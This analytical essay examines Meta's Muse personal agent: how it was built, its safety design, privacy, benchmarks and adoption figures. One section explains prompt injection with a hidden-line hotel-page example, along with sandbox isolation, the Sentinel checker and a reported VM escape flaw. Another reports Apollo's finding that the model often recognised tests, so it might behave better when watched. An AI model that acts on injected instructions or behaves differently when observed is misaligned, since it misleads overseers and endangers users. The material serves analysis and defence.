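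These interviews are good evidence for the order of events and what the team was trying to do, especially where public statements from the time agree, but much weaker evidence about results. Wang told Senra about a friend, the head of a company worth around $100 billion, who left an identity document on a private jet and used Muse to arrange a courier to retrieve it. The story may well be true, but Wang chose it because the errand succeeded.

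### Resentment and shared credit

Some Meta employees have a less cheerful view of the same period. In her October profile of Wang for The Wall Street Journal, Meghan Bobrowsky credits him with taking Muse to the top of the app charts and bringing Meta back into the AI race, but reports that he caused resentment among staff. Doubts about him predated the app. Murphy interviewed current and former employees and associates of Wang for the Financial Times article *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*. The article, which Ars Technica republished in June as *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*, describes him as beginning to get results while facing criticism of his experience, early research problems and complicated internal politics.

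The wider company was in turmoil. In the spring of 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to new roles, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Many staff also objected to an internal AI training programme they regarded as surveillance. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported open anger in a division of 6,500 people where Meta had assigned elite engineers to label data. Bosworth called that reorganisation "atrocious".

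Wang is not responsible for all of this turmoil. Zuckerberg runs the company and, as Fortune (2026) notes, created the Applied AI unit. But the turmoil makes it harder to picture Muse as the work of a small, happy team. Wang says that fewer than 200 people built the Muse model and product. More people than that report directly to him, so the figure must leave out some of his own researchers. It probably also omits many of the people who built the data centres, prepared training data and worked on the earlier models that Muse depended on.

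Wang told Senra that a product needs one coherent idea behind it, or it becomes a monster stitched together from every manager's favourite feature. Asked who best represented that idea in Muse, he named Friedman. Friedman in turn credits Steinberger with much of what made the experience work, and Zuckerberg supplied the money and decided when to launch. Wang assembled the lab, argued for a personal agent when most of the industry was competing for programmers as customers, and kept the model's training focused on that goal. That substantial achievement gives Gates good reason to praise him as a leader, though by Wang's own account he was not Muse's chief designer.

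## How Muse works, according to Meta's documents

The most detailed public description of Muse's design is *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which Meta published on the day of the US launch. Tarek Sheasha, a software engineer and vice president at MSL, writes that most of the project's effort went into making the agent operate more safely, whereas Wang emphasizes seven months spent on reliability. The team had given Muse access to their own inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, with mixed results.

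Sheasha's design assumes that the agent will make mistakes and that attackers will try to control it through the material it reads. They usually do this by prompt injection, planting text in a web page or email that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. For example, a hotel's page might contain a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to forward the visitor's email. A language model receives the user's request and the hotel's page as one run of text, so it can confuse the two. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledged that the first version of the model was susceptible to such attacks when it worked as an agent. Meta has since trained the model to be aware of them. It also built the surrounding system to limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

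### One computer, two compartments

Each user's virtual machine runs Linux and stores their files, data and logins for connected services. Muse can write and run its own programs there. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) discusses an outside observation of one such machine, which had two virtual processor cores, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, roughly the same as a cheap laptop. Meta has not guaranteed the same resources to everyone.

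A machine that size is far too small to run Muse Spark. The model runs on Meta's shared servers, so some of the user's data has to leave the virtual machine whenever Muse decides what to do next. Sheasha says that Meta sends out limited data for this purpose and for telemetry (technical data about the software's performance). XenoSpectrum reports that the browser can also run outside the virtual machine, although Sheasha describes it as part of the machine. Either way, the work happens on Meta's hardware, but "your own computer" is a loose description because some of that work happens outside the user's virtual machine.

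The virtual machine has two compartments. The inner one, which Sheasha calls the runtime cell, holds the user's working files and the harness, the program that passes information between the user, the model and the tools. Muse handles untrusted material such as web pages inside the cell, so Meta keeps the security services outside it. One of these services, hatch-safety, is named after Muse's old codename and uses separate models to screen the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and dangerous uses.

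On Linux, the root account normally has complete control of a computer. Muse can have root inside the cell, but outside it that account has only an ordinary user's permissions. The cell also has its own file system and limited access to the core of the operating system. An attacker who took over everything inside the cell would still have to break out to reach the more sensitive data.

### Booking a trip

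Suppose a user in Denver asks Muse to book a weekend in Chicago for under $900. Muse works on this in a loop. The harness sends the model the request, any relevant notes and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening an airline's website. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model for the next decision. A booking could easily take dozens of rounds. Muse can also start sub-agents, extra copies that each handle part of the job, so one might compare flights while another looks at hotels.

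The table applies Meta's general rules to this invented trip. The exact screens may differ.

| Step | What Muse sees | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The message, plus stored details such as a preference for aisle seats | Nothing |
| Plan | The same details and the list of tools | Nothing, though Muse may ask a question |
| Check the dates | Calendar entries, through a connector | Access to the calendar, given when the user connected it |
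| Search | Airline and hotel pages in the browser | Usually nothing |
| Sign in to the airline | The user's account pages, but not the password | Sharing the login with Muse |
| Book and pay | The itinerary, price and passenger details, but not the real card number | The purchase |
| Report back | The confirmation | Any email that Muse sends about the trip |

Muse accesses the calendar through a connector that Meta built with the calendar service's provider. Each connector comes with a "skill", written instructions for the model on how to use the connected service well. Muse can also write its own connector for a service that has a programming interface (API).

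Muse uses a web browser for the many companies that offer no such access. Gosschalk, in *Population Two Arrives*, describes asking Muse to book a flight through his United Airlines account. Muse replied that it had no direct connection to United but could sign in through a browser, and then booked the flight. Gosschalk was writing for Arkose Labs, which sells companies protection against automated traffic, so he has a commercial reason to find this alarming. His booking shows that using the browser works at least sometimes, which is why Muse can reach businesses that never agreed to deal with agents.

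Muse signs in without seeing the password. According to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, the agent uses surrogate tokens in place of the real credentials, which stay in an encrypted vault. A malicious page therefore can't trick Muse into revealing the password. But once Muse has signed in, an attacker who controls it could still change a booking or read the customer's details.

Payment through Link works similarly, with a one-time card number in place of the real one. Meta says Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. For eligible purchases, these include free cover for lost or damaged items, refunds when a price drops, and free returns. They are more useful for goods such as a coat than for a flight booked for the wrong day. Meta also promised support for the payment service Shop Pay and the password manager 1Password.

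Meta hopes to earn money at this step. In his Connect keynote, Zuckerberg said that the company expected over time to profit "by taking a small fee from transactions" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Muse's mission*). Reece welcomed this as a way to avoid some of the problems that advertising causes. But the fee creates a milder problem. If Meta earns money when Muse books the Chicago trip and nothing when Muse suggests staying at home, Meta has a financial reason to prefer an agent that encourages spending.

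### What Sentinel checks

Sentinel stands between Muse and the internet. It runs on the user's virtual machine but separately from the agent, and Sheasha says Muse cannot override it. Axios reported at the launch that when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and notifies the user if it can't find one.

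The policies can be fairly narrow. Constantin notes that Sentinel treats reading and writing separately and that permissions have time limits. A user might let Muse read email but not send it. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. For the Chicago trip, Muse needs to see whether a weekend is free but doesn't need to delete appointments.

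Sentinel resembles the outer layer of fixed rules that Gates described on *Decoder*, because Muse can't skip Sentinel's checks. But Gates meant ordinary software, while Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that an AI model makes some of its decisions. A persuasive message might lead such a model to make an exception.

Sentinel also can't detect when Muse has misinterpreted the request. If Muse chooses a flight on the wrong weekend, the airline is still real, the price is within budget and the purchase is the kind the user wanted, so the user has to notice the wrong date on the approval screen.

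After the booking, users can check a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Someone who spots the mistake there the same evening may still be able to cancel.

### Memory and work that nobody requested

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. An agent seems to remember because its software stores notes and adds the relevant ones to the text that the model receives. Muse keeps its notes on the user's virtual machine with the user's other data. Some are probably in plain text files, as OpenClaw's are, since the two agents use several of the same file names.

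Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once. It can also combine them with material from other apps. In Meta's example, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Choosing which notes matter is difficult. If Muse retrieves too few, it may book a middle seat for someone who always wants the aisle. It may also retrieve an old note and plan the weekend around a diet the user has given up. An outdated note can be worse than none, because Muse may act on it long after the user has forgotten mentioning the subject.

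People can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. Meta does not explain in its launch post whether this also deletes the message the detail came from, or what happens if Meta has already used that message to train a model.

Muse starts work without a new request partly through scheduling. Sheasha mentions crons, jobs that a Linux computer runs at set times. A cron could start Muse every morning to check the fare to Chicago and message the user if it has fallen. XenoSpectrum reports that a user's files persist even though the same virtual machine doesn't run indefinitely, so Meta can presumably start a machine when a job is due instead of running one all day.

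Muse also makes suggestions that don't follow from any goal the user has set. In one sample message, from a promotional image that Constantin reproduces, Muse offers to order Halloween costumes, though it would still need approval to buy them. To make a good suggestion, it has to know something about the household, so people who want an agent that anticipates their needs have to accept that it will read a good deal of their information unprompted.

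### What Meta can see and use

Meta says that Muse does not share conversations, or the data in a user's virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems. This promise does not cover training. Meta may train on what people send to its models unless they turn this off, according to Axios.

Constantin describes the advertising promise as a policy rather than a property of the system. Meta could change the policy, or an employee could break it, without having to get past any technical barrier. Meta's rules also forbid it to look inside users' virtual machines, but David Singleton, MSL's vice president of engineering for consumer products, admitted to WIRED that it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE.

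The promise also may not cover all the data about what Muse does. Many online shops report sales to Meta to measure whether their advertisements work. If Muse orders a suitcase from one of them, the shop might report the sale like any other. Meta would then learn about the purchase without taking anything from the conversation or the virtual machine.

### Confidential VM

In September, Meta promised a version called Muse Confidential VM by the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. WIRED, which saw a draft of the technical paper, reported that users would manage the keys on their own devices. Meta is working on it with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal.

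Encrypting stored files is relatively easy, but an agent that searches for flights while its user is asleep has to decrypt them on a computer in Meta's data centre to read them. Meta plans to do this inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the company that operates it. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, written for an earlier WhatsApp feature, defines such an environment partly as one where unauthorised parties, such as Meta, cannot view data while it is in use. The processor typically keeps the environment's memory encrypted, so an engineer who copied it would get only scrambled data.

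The user also needs to know which software is running inside, because a dishonest program could send everything to Meta. Systems of this kind usually deal with the problem in four steps:

1. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts.
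4. The device releases the user's key only if they match.

The check does little good if the fingerprint omits something important. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp system before Muse existed. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the firm advises developers to measure all critical data, never to trust unmeasured data, and to test whether the system detects misbehaving components. Meta therefore has experience with this technology and with outside scrutiny of it, but the audit did not cover Muse. An agent is probably harder to protect than a tool for summarising messages, because it keeps personal data for months and regularly contacts other websites.

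The virtual machine and the servers that run the model would need equivalent protection, because the servers receive personal data at every step of a task. For WhatsApp, Meta used specialised AMD and Nvidia hardware to keep data private during processing.

Better privacy would also weaken the monitoring that Gates counts on to keep near-term risk manageable. If Confidential VM works as Meta describes, Meta's staff could not read the conversations of a user they suspected of planning an attack. Automated filters could still run inside the protected environment, and Meta would have to rely on them much more.

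Confidential VM appears not to have shipped by early December 2026. Until it does, Muse users have to trust Meta to follow its own rules.

### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

In April, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* described the original model as able to reason, interpret images, use tools and coordinate several agents. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark*, a mode that ran multiple agents in parallel scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Meta also said it could match its older Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the computing power in the main stage of training.

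The app launched on a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released on 2 September, six days before Muse. Meta said that this version was significantly better at coding and agent tasks. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" and said that many of its improvements would help personal agents. He later said that Muse uses a specially trained variant.

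Muse Wonder, announced on 12 October, did not immediately replace Muse Spark. Meta made the new model available to programmers that day but said only that it would "soon" come to Muse, starting with subscribers. Meta also planned to use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone else. Most people using the app when Gates praised it were therefore probably still using Muse Spark. Muse Wonder Full, the larger version, went to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's programming tool.

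Meta stresses two abilities that matter to an agent. "Active Memory" means carrying details across conversations and retrieving them when relevant. "Active Focus" means continuing with a difficult task, trying another approach after a failure and asking for clarification when necessary. On the Chicago trip, a model with good focus would look for another hotel if the first were full and check with the user before exceeding the budget.

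The clearest published score is from a memory test called MemoryBench, on which Meta gave Muse Wonder 85.6, against 81.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports these figures and notes that MemoryBench is Meta's internal test and that Meta's description does not give the number of questions.

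The number of questions affects how likely it is that the 4.1-point lead was luck. If each question is marked right or wrong and the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the top two scores would be about 3.7 points with 200 questions, so the lead could easily be luck. With 2,000 questions it would be about 1.2 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. The Stochastic Parrot tried to run its own comparison, but its privacy settings prevented it from using Wonder. Four other models, including Opus 5.5 and Astra, answered all 24 of its questions correctly, so the test was too easy to rank them.

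Meta also compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on familiar tasks, which it had targeted in the later stages of training, and unfamiliar tasks, which it had not. Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when they had more computing time to answer. But at a given score on the familiar tasks, Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than Spark's results would predict. Meta attributes this to the larger model underlying Wonder. This may be the more important result for Muse, since no company can train an agent on every combination of errands that people will bring. But the comparison covers only Meta's own models, and Meta chose the tasks.

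Meta also evaluated Wonder on legal, financial and health work and on long software projects, and reported leading results in several areas. None of these tests measures how often the finished app books the right trip.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta acknowledges the model can give inaccurate answers, make mistakes in tasks with many steps, have trouble with spatial understanding and perform better in some languages than others. Meta recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action, as Muse already requires for purchases. Meta could not rule out that Wonder would pose a high risk of chemical or biological misuse without safeguards. It judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them in place, and promised a fuller safety report.

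### What outsiders have tested

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models behave deceptively, assessed the first Muse Spark. According to daily.dev, Apollo found high evaluation awareness, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Meta reported that the model rarely deceived people and showed little tendency to game its training scores, the fault that worries Gates. Those findings are harder to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than on a real task. Apollo's assessment predates the version that runs the app.

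Before the launch, Meta invited some security researchers to attack Muse through a private bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. It opened the programme to everyone on 8 September. The programme offers up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Rewards that large give skilled people a good reason to look for weaknesses, but the programme doesn't replace a published audit, which would set out what the auditors examined and what they found to be sound.

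The separation between Muse and the rest of Meta's systems had at least one serious flaw shortly before release. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that the flaw could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases.

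## How many people use Muse, and whether they pay

On Meta's quarterly earnings call on 21 October 2026, six weeks after the American launch, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse and that about 25% of them used it daily. That is a lot of users for a new app, but it is less certain how many will stay, and Meta has disclosed hardly anything about how many pay.

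### What Zuckerberg told the analysts

东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) contains a slightly abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call, so it conveys the sense of Zuckerberg's remarks more reliably than their exact wording. In it, he says that about 25% of the people who have finished setting up Muse use it on any given day. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, wrote that one-quarter of adopters use it daily.

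The first version doesn't require anyone to be a daily user. If all 10 million people used Muse on one day in four, 25% of them would be using it on any given day, but none would be using it every day. Some people surely do use it every day and others have stopped, but we can't tell from a single day's figure how many people are in each group.

Meta also doesn't appear to have explained what counts as using Muse, which is harder to define for an agent than for a chatbot. Muse sends its users messages, and if opening one counts, those messages generate some of its daily use. Counting only people who open the app could instead understate use, since someone whose Muse checks a fare every morning may benefit from it all week without opening the app.

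Around 1 October, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, out of more than 4 million who used it in some way, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. So perhaps a quarter of its weekly users didn't prompt it that week. They may have been reading its messages, approving an action it had proposed, or just looking around.

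Zuckerberg also compared Muse with Threads, the text-based social network that Meta launched in July 2023, saying Muse's figure was "more than twice the level that Threads started at". In 东方财富网's translation, he is talking about retention, the share of new users who still use a product a stated number of days after they started. Osmonbekov puts the remark straight after the number of users, but Zuckerberg can't have been comparing user numbers, because Threads gained about 100 million users in its first five days.

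That reading makes sense, but it sets a low bar, because most of the people who rushed to Threads had stopped using it daily within weeks. Threads had a very rich owner willing to keep working on it, and it recovered. Zuckerberg told the same analysts that it now has more monthly users than X. Muse has the same owner, so its early figures, good or bad, may be a poor guide to its size in a few years.

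### From 83,000 downloads to 10 million

Muse started slowly. Sunil (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*, reported about 83,000 iPhone downloads in the United States by 11 September, though that was enough for second place in Apple's chart. Downloads surged a week later. Dominguez (2026), in *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote*, cites estimates from Apptopia, an outside firm that measures app use, of 2.8 million downloads in 12 days, including 264,000 in the United States on 19 September alone.

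Muse had passed 5 million downloads by 1 October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). Sensor Tower, another firm that estimates app use, then found that it had passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days of the launch. Muse was the 12th app to do so (Mendes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*) since Sensor Tower began keeping track in October 2015 (男子ハック, 2026, *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破*). Most of the other 11 were games.

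EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's slightly later totals of 10.2 million downloads in the United States and 10.9 million worldwide. It also reports that the estimated number of daily users had risen by 15% in a week.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | 83,000 US iPhone downloads | Sunil |
| About 20 September | 2.8 million downloads; 642,000 daily users on US phones | Dominguez, from Apptopia |
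| About 1 October | Over 3 million people prompting weekly; over 4 million using it weekly in some way | The Information, from Meta's internal data |
| 16 October | 2.5 million daily users | EconoTimes, from Sensor Tower |
| About 20 October | 10.2 million US downloads; 10.9 million worldwide | EconoTimes, from Sensor Tower |
| 21 October | Over 10 million people set up; about 25% using it on a given day | Osmonbekov and 东方财富网, from Zuckerberg |

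A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million, which matches Sensor Tower's estimate of daily users five days before the call. This is reassuring, because Sensor Tower published first and had no obvious reason to help Meta. The match is only approximate, though. Zuckerberg rounded both of his numbers, and he presumably also counted people who use Muse on the web or in WhatsApp, whom a firm that tracks phone apps could miss. And if daily use kept growing by 15% a week, Sensor Tower's figure would have reached nearly 2.8 million by the day of the call. Both sources put daily use somewhere between 2 and 3 million people, and the numbers are too rough to narrow that range much.

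The totals of 10 million are weaker evidence for each other. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) treats Meta's number as confirmation of Sensor Tower's, but Meta counted people who had finished setting up an agent, while Sensor Tower counted installations. If everyone Meta counted used the phone app, more than nine in ten people who downloaded it must have completed the set-up, an unusually high share. It is more likely that some of Meta's 10 million never installed the phone app.

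As of early December, neither Meta nor Sensor Tower appears to have published newer figures for daily use or retention. The figures here therefore predate Muse's British and European releases and its first Christmas shopping season.

### What a quarter of all accounts means

Companies often judge how habit-forming an app is by dividing its daily users by its monthly users. Zuckerberg divided Muse's daily users by the number of people who had ever set it up, which can give a very different result.

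If a recipe app has 1,000 accounts, and 400 people open it in a 30-day period and 100 on a typical day, its daily users are 25% of its monthly users but only 10% of all accounts. For an old app, Zuckerberg's method of dividing by all accounts gives a lower percentage because it includes people who lost interest years ago.

Muse was too new for this to matter much. Anyone who set it up in the 30 days before the call counted as a monthly user, and by Apptopia's estimate only about 2.8 million downloads were older than that. If all of those early users had left, Muse would still have had around 7.2 million monthly users, and its 2.5 million daily users would have been about 35% of them. If none had left, the share would have been 25%. The actual share must be between the two, as long as downloads are a fair stand-in for accounts.

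A rush of new users can also temporarily raise the share of all accounts used on a given day. Suppose people use the recipe app on 35% of days during their first two weeks and on 15% of days after that. If half of the 1,000 accounts are new, 175 new users and 75 others open it on a typical day, which is 25% of the total. If sign-ups then stop, everyone will be past their first two weeks by the end of the next two, and only 150 people will open it on a typical day. The share will have fallen to 15%, even though people lose interest no faster than before.

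Muse had a similar rush of new users. Sensor Tower estimated that 23% of its American users came back 14 days after installing it. If 23% of the 5 million people who had downloaded Muse by 1 October were using it on 16 October, they accounted for about 1.15 million of the 2.5 million daily users. More than half of that day's users had therefore probably installed it within about the previous two weeks.

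The 25% share was not necessarily about to collapse. Apptopia's September estimates imply a daily share of about 23% (642,000 out of 2.8 million), so it had held steady for a month as the first users grew used to the app. But new people kept signing up throughout that time, and sign-ups had not slowed in October, so these figures don't show whether the share will hold once they do.

### How many people come back

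Retention avoids most of this trouble because it is measured from the day each person installs an app. Sensor Tower put Muse's retention at 30% after 7 days and 23% after 14. ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok averaged 19% after 7 days and 16% after 14.

These are Muse's best numbers. Seven in ten new users were counted as absent on the seventh day, which is normal for a phone app. That figure also overstates how many people Muse lost, because firms that measure retention usually count only people who opened the app on that particular day. Someone who used Muse on the sixth and eighth days but not the seventh would not count as retained.

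However, Muse's lead shrank from 11 percentage points after one week to 7 after two. In the second week, Muse lost 23% of its remaining users, while the three rivals lost about 16%. If each kept losing users at the same rate every time the number of days doubled, Muse would keep only a small lead, with about 18% of its new users returning on day 28 and 14% on day 56, compared with 13% and 11% for the rivals.

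Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, and Zuckerberg gave the analysts a reason to expect better. In the translated call, he says that retention improves the longer early users have had Muse, and that Muse Wonder has already raised both activity and retention. The first claim may be true only because people who were never very interested have left. He made the second claim nine days after Meta announced Wonder, too soon for anyone to have measured its effect on 14-day retention.

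A bigger weakness of the comparison with rivals is that it averages three very different apps. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ChatGPT kept 35% of its new users after a week and the other two kept 11% each. The average would be the 19% that Sensor Tower found, but Muse would be behind ChatGPT.

It's also unclear whether the rivals' figures come from their own first weeks or from the autumn of 2026. If they come from the autumn, Sensor Tower was comparing people eager to try something new with people who had put off installing ChatGPT's app for more than three years. The eager group would probably keep using an app longer, whichever one they had chosen.

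### Advertising and the comparison with ChatGPT

Meta has advertised Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse accounted for 39% of what Meta spent advertising its own products in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. 男子ハック specifies that these shares cover spending in the United States, and EconoTimes notes that they don't establish how many dollars Meta spent. Muse also rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands in how often people saw its advertisements.

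Dominguez argues that advertising played no part in Muse's early growth. Muse's first television advertisement aired nationally on the weekend of 19 September, and he says there was no advertising before then. That is hard to reconcile with Sensor Tower's 23% figure for September, unless Meta did nearly all of the month's spending in the last ten or eleven days. Meta may also have been buying online advertisements that Dominguez overlooked.

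Even so, he has a point about the order of events. Muse had about 2.8 million downloads by the time the television campaign began, and two of its three busiest days up to then came before that weekend. Press coverage and word of mouth must have led to many of those early downloads. But the other 7 million or so came during the campaign, and nobody outside Meta can tell how many of them would have happened without it.

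Meta can also reach people without buying anything, through its own apps, which an average of 3.64 billion people use each day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The last app before Muse to pass 10 million American downloads in 40 days was Threads, also a Meta app. Meta's size very likely helped both.

Advertising may also weaken the retention figures. People who install an app because of an advertisement tend to be less committed than people who went looking for it. Everyone in Sensor Tower's 14-day figure had installed Muse by early October at the latest, when the campaign was just starting. People who installed it in October might not stay as long.

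The usual comparison with ChatGPT therefore needs some care. The Sensor Tower estimates below cover the first 40 days of each phone app.

| App | US downloads in first 40 days | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Over 10 million | On iPhones and Android phones from the first day, with heavy advertising |
| ChatGPT | 3.7 million | Already on the web for about six months; iPhone only at first |
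| Grok | 500,000 | Already available through X |
| Claude | 200,000 | Already on the web |

When OpenAI released ChatGPT's iPhone app in May 2023, people had been able to use the website for months, and many regular users didn't need an app. The Android version came out in July, after the 40 days were over, so a large share of Americans couldn't have downloaded ChatGPT's app during the period used for the comparison, which Muse won by nearly three to one.

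Apptopia's estimates allow a fairer comparison because they include iPhone downloads for both apps. In their first 12 days in the United States and Canada, Muse had 1.8 million iPhone downloads and ChatGPT had 1.3 million, which cuts Muse's lead to about 40%. Worldwide, ChatGPT's app had about 15 million downloads in its first 40 days, more than Muse's 10.9 million, though OpenAI had opened the app to many more countries by then.

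Apptopia also found that 642,000 people a day were using Muse on American phones after 12 days, compared with 231,000 for ChatGPT's app at the same age. These figures again exclude people who used ChatGPT on the web. Muse had one of the fastest starts of any app that isn't a game, but the figures don't show that the public took to Muse faster than to ChatGPT, because they leave out the months in which ChatGPT first became famous. ChatGPT's total audience is still far larger than Muse's.

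### What people buy through Muse

Zuckerberg told the analysts that shopping is the most common use of Muse and that the average purchase is more than $200. Email, calendars and other personal organisation are also popular. He added that more than a quarter of users shop with it, but reports disagree about which users he meant.

In 东方财富网's translation, more than a quarter of all Muse users do something connected with shopping. Сизов writes that over a quarter of "engaged" users who had bought something had an average purchase above $200. That would be an odd statistic to offer investors, and he has probably combined two separate facts. The word "engaged" may still come from Zuckerberg. If so, he was describing a quarter of a smaller group, whose size he did not give. Osmonbekov reports the $200 average but leaves out the quarter.

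If the group is all 10 million people who had set up Muse, at least 2.5 million of them shopped with it, compared with about 625,000 if the group is only the 2.5 million who use Muse on a given day. At one $200 purchase each, these shoppers would have spent $500 million or $125 million, respectively. Either total could be too high, because "connected with shopping" might include people who asked Muse to compare products but bought nothing.

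The average can also mislead. It includes travel, according to 东方财富网's summary, and a few expensive trips can raise it a lot. Nine grocery orders of $20 and one holiday at $1,900 average $208, although none of those purchases is close to $208. A median, the amount that half of all purchases fall below, would give a better idea of what people trust Muse to buy, but Meta doesn't seem to have published one.

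Zuckerberg also said that in the first week Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits because "the volumes were above what any of us expected". Stripe declined to comment when Osmonbekov asked. Downloads were slow that week, so the original limits must have been modest. This is better evidence that the earliest users were keen to spend than that there were many of them.

The other sign came from Plaid, which connects apps to people's bank accounts. Plaid had told Meta that it had never seen so much activity through its connector on any other service. That suggests a good number of people were willing to connect their bank accounts to Muse, a more serious step than downloading a free app. But an agent can check an account many times to answer one question, so heavy traffic doesn't necessarily mean a large number of people.

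### What Muse earns and what it costs

When people spend $200 through Muse, the money goes to a shop, so the spending doesn't show whether they would pay for Muse itself. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) raised that question on 23 September, and Meta still doesn't appear to have published how many subscribers Muse has.

Meta's plan doesn't depend on most people subscribing. Zuckerberg told the analysts that merchants would pay the transaction fee he had mentioned at Connect, as a commission on sales that Muse helps complete. He also said that businesses, as well as heavy users, could subscribe. According to 东方财富网, he added that users would be able to link Muse to Meta's other services to improve the content and advertisements they see there. Given Meta's promise about advertising, this would presumably require the user's consent, but it would give the advertising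 business a way to benefit from Muse.

Zuckerberg said Meta already earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its other apps, and he expects Muse to do better than that over time. Meta would struggle to earn that much from commissions alone. With a hypothetical 2% commission, a person would have to buy $15,000 worth of goods and travel through Muse each year for Meta to earn $300. Most households would not spend that much, so Meta would need a higher rate or a good deal of subscription income.

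Shops also have to cooperate. Dominguez reports that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site within two weeks of the launch, citing data security. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, admitted that adoption "will likely be uneven" because businesses are wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers. Meta is working with Walmart and the online-shop company Shopify on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. That could make purchases more reliable than sending Muse through a website built for people. But it would also give Meta more influence over which shops get the business, which Osmonbekov sees as a reason for retailers to hesitate.

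Muse is expensive to run. Zuckerberg said it needs a lot of computing in the short term, and according to 东方财富网's summary, this is why Meta had not released it worldwide. He expects Muse to use computing more than ten times as efficiently within a year, and thinks it could be highly profitable within several years if progress continues.

Meta has not disclosed what an average user costs, but a rough calculation shows why the tenfold improvement in efficiency matters. If a million tokens cost Meta 10 cents (again an invented figure), a person who used the whole free allowance of 100 million a week would cost $10 a week, or $520 a year, which is probably more than Meta earns from that person's use of Facebook and Instagram. With ten times the efficiency, the cost would be $52 a year, which a modest commission might cover. Most people use far less than their allowance, so the average is surely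 lower, but the heaviest free users could easily cost more than they ever bring in.

For now, advertising on the older apps pays for all this, and it brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter. But Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other capital projects in those three months, and $2.1 billion more cash left the company than came in. In *Meta's Muse AI*, Sunny K S links such costs to Zuckerberg's wish to earn from Muse sooner. 东方财富网's summary of the call suggests that AI products may begin to add revenue in 2027, but that large-scale income will take longer.

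Citigroup has forecast that Muse will bring in $27 billion a year by 2030. At $300 a person per year, that would take 90 million users, equal to about a third of the adult population of the United States. If it all came from a 2% commission, people would have to spend $1.35 trillion a year through Muse, roughly what Americans now spend online in total. The forecast isn't absurd, given that Meta says it is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people. But it depends on Muse becoming much bigger than it was in October, and on shops paying to deal with it.

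### Popularity as evidence of quality

The 2.5 million daily users are better evidence that Muse is good than the 10 million set-ups. People may install an app because of an advertisement, but they are much less likely to return two weeks later for that reason. Many people evidently find Muse useful or at least entertaining.

The purchases may be even stronger evidence. Because Muse is meant to get approval before it buys anything, each completed order means that somebody looked at the agent's choice and accepted it, which is a stricter test than chatbots usually face. But people approve an order before they know how it will turn out, so a first purchase shows only that they trust Muse. Coming back for a second shows that they were satisfied. The share of buyers who purchase again and the share who send items back would therefore be more informative than the $200 average, but Meta has published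 neither.

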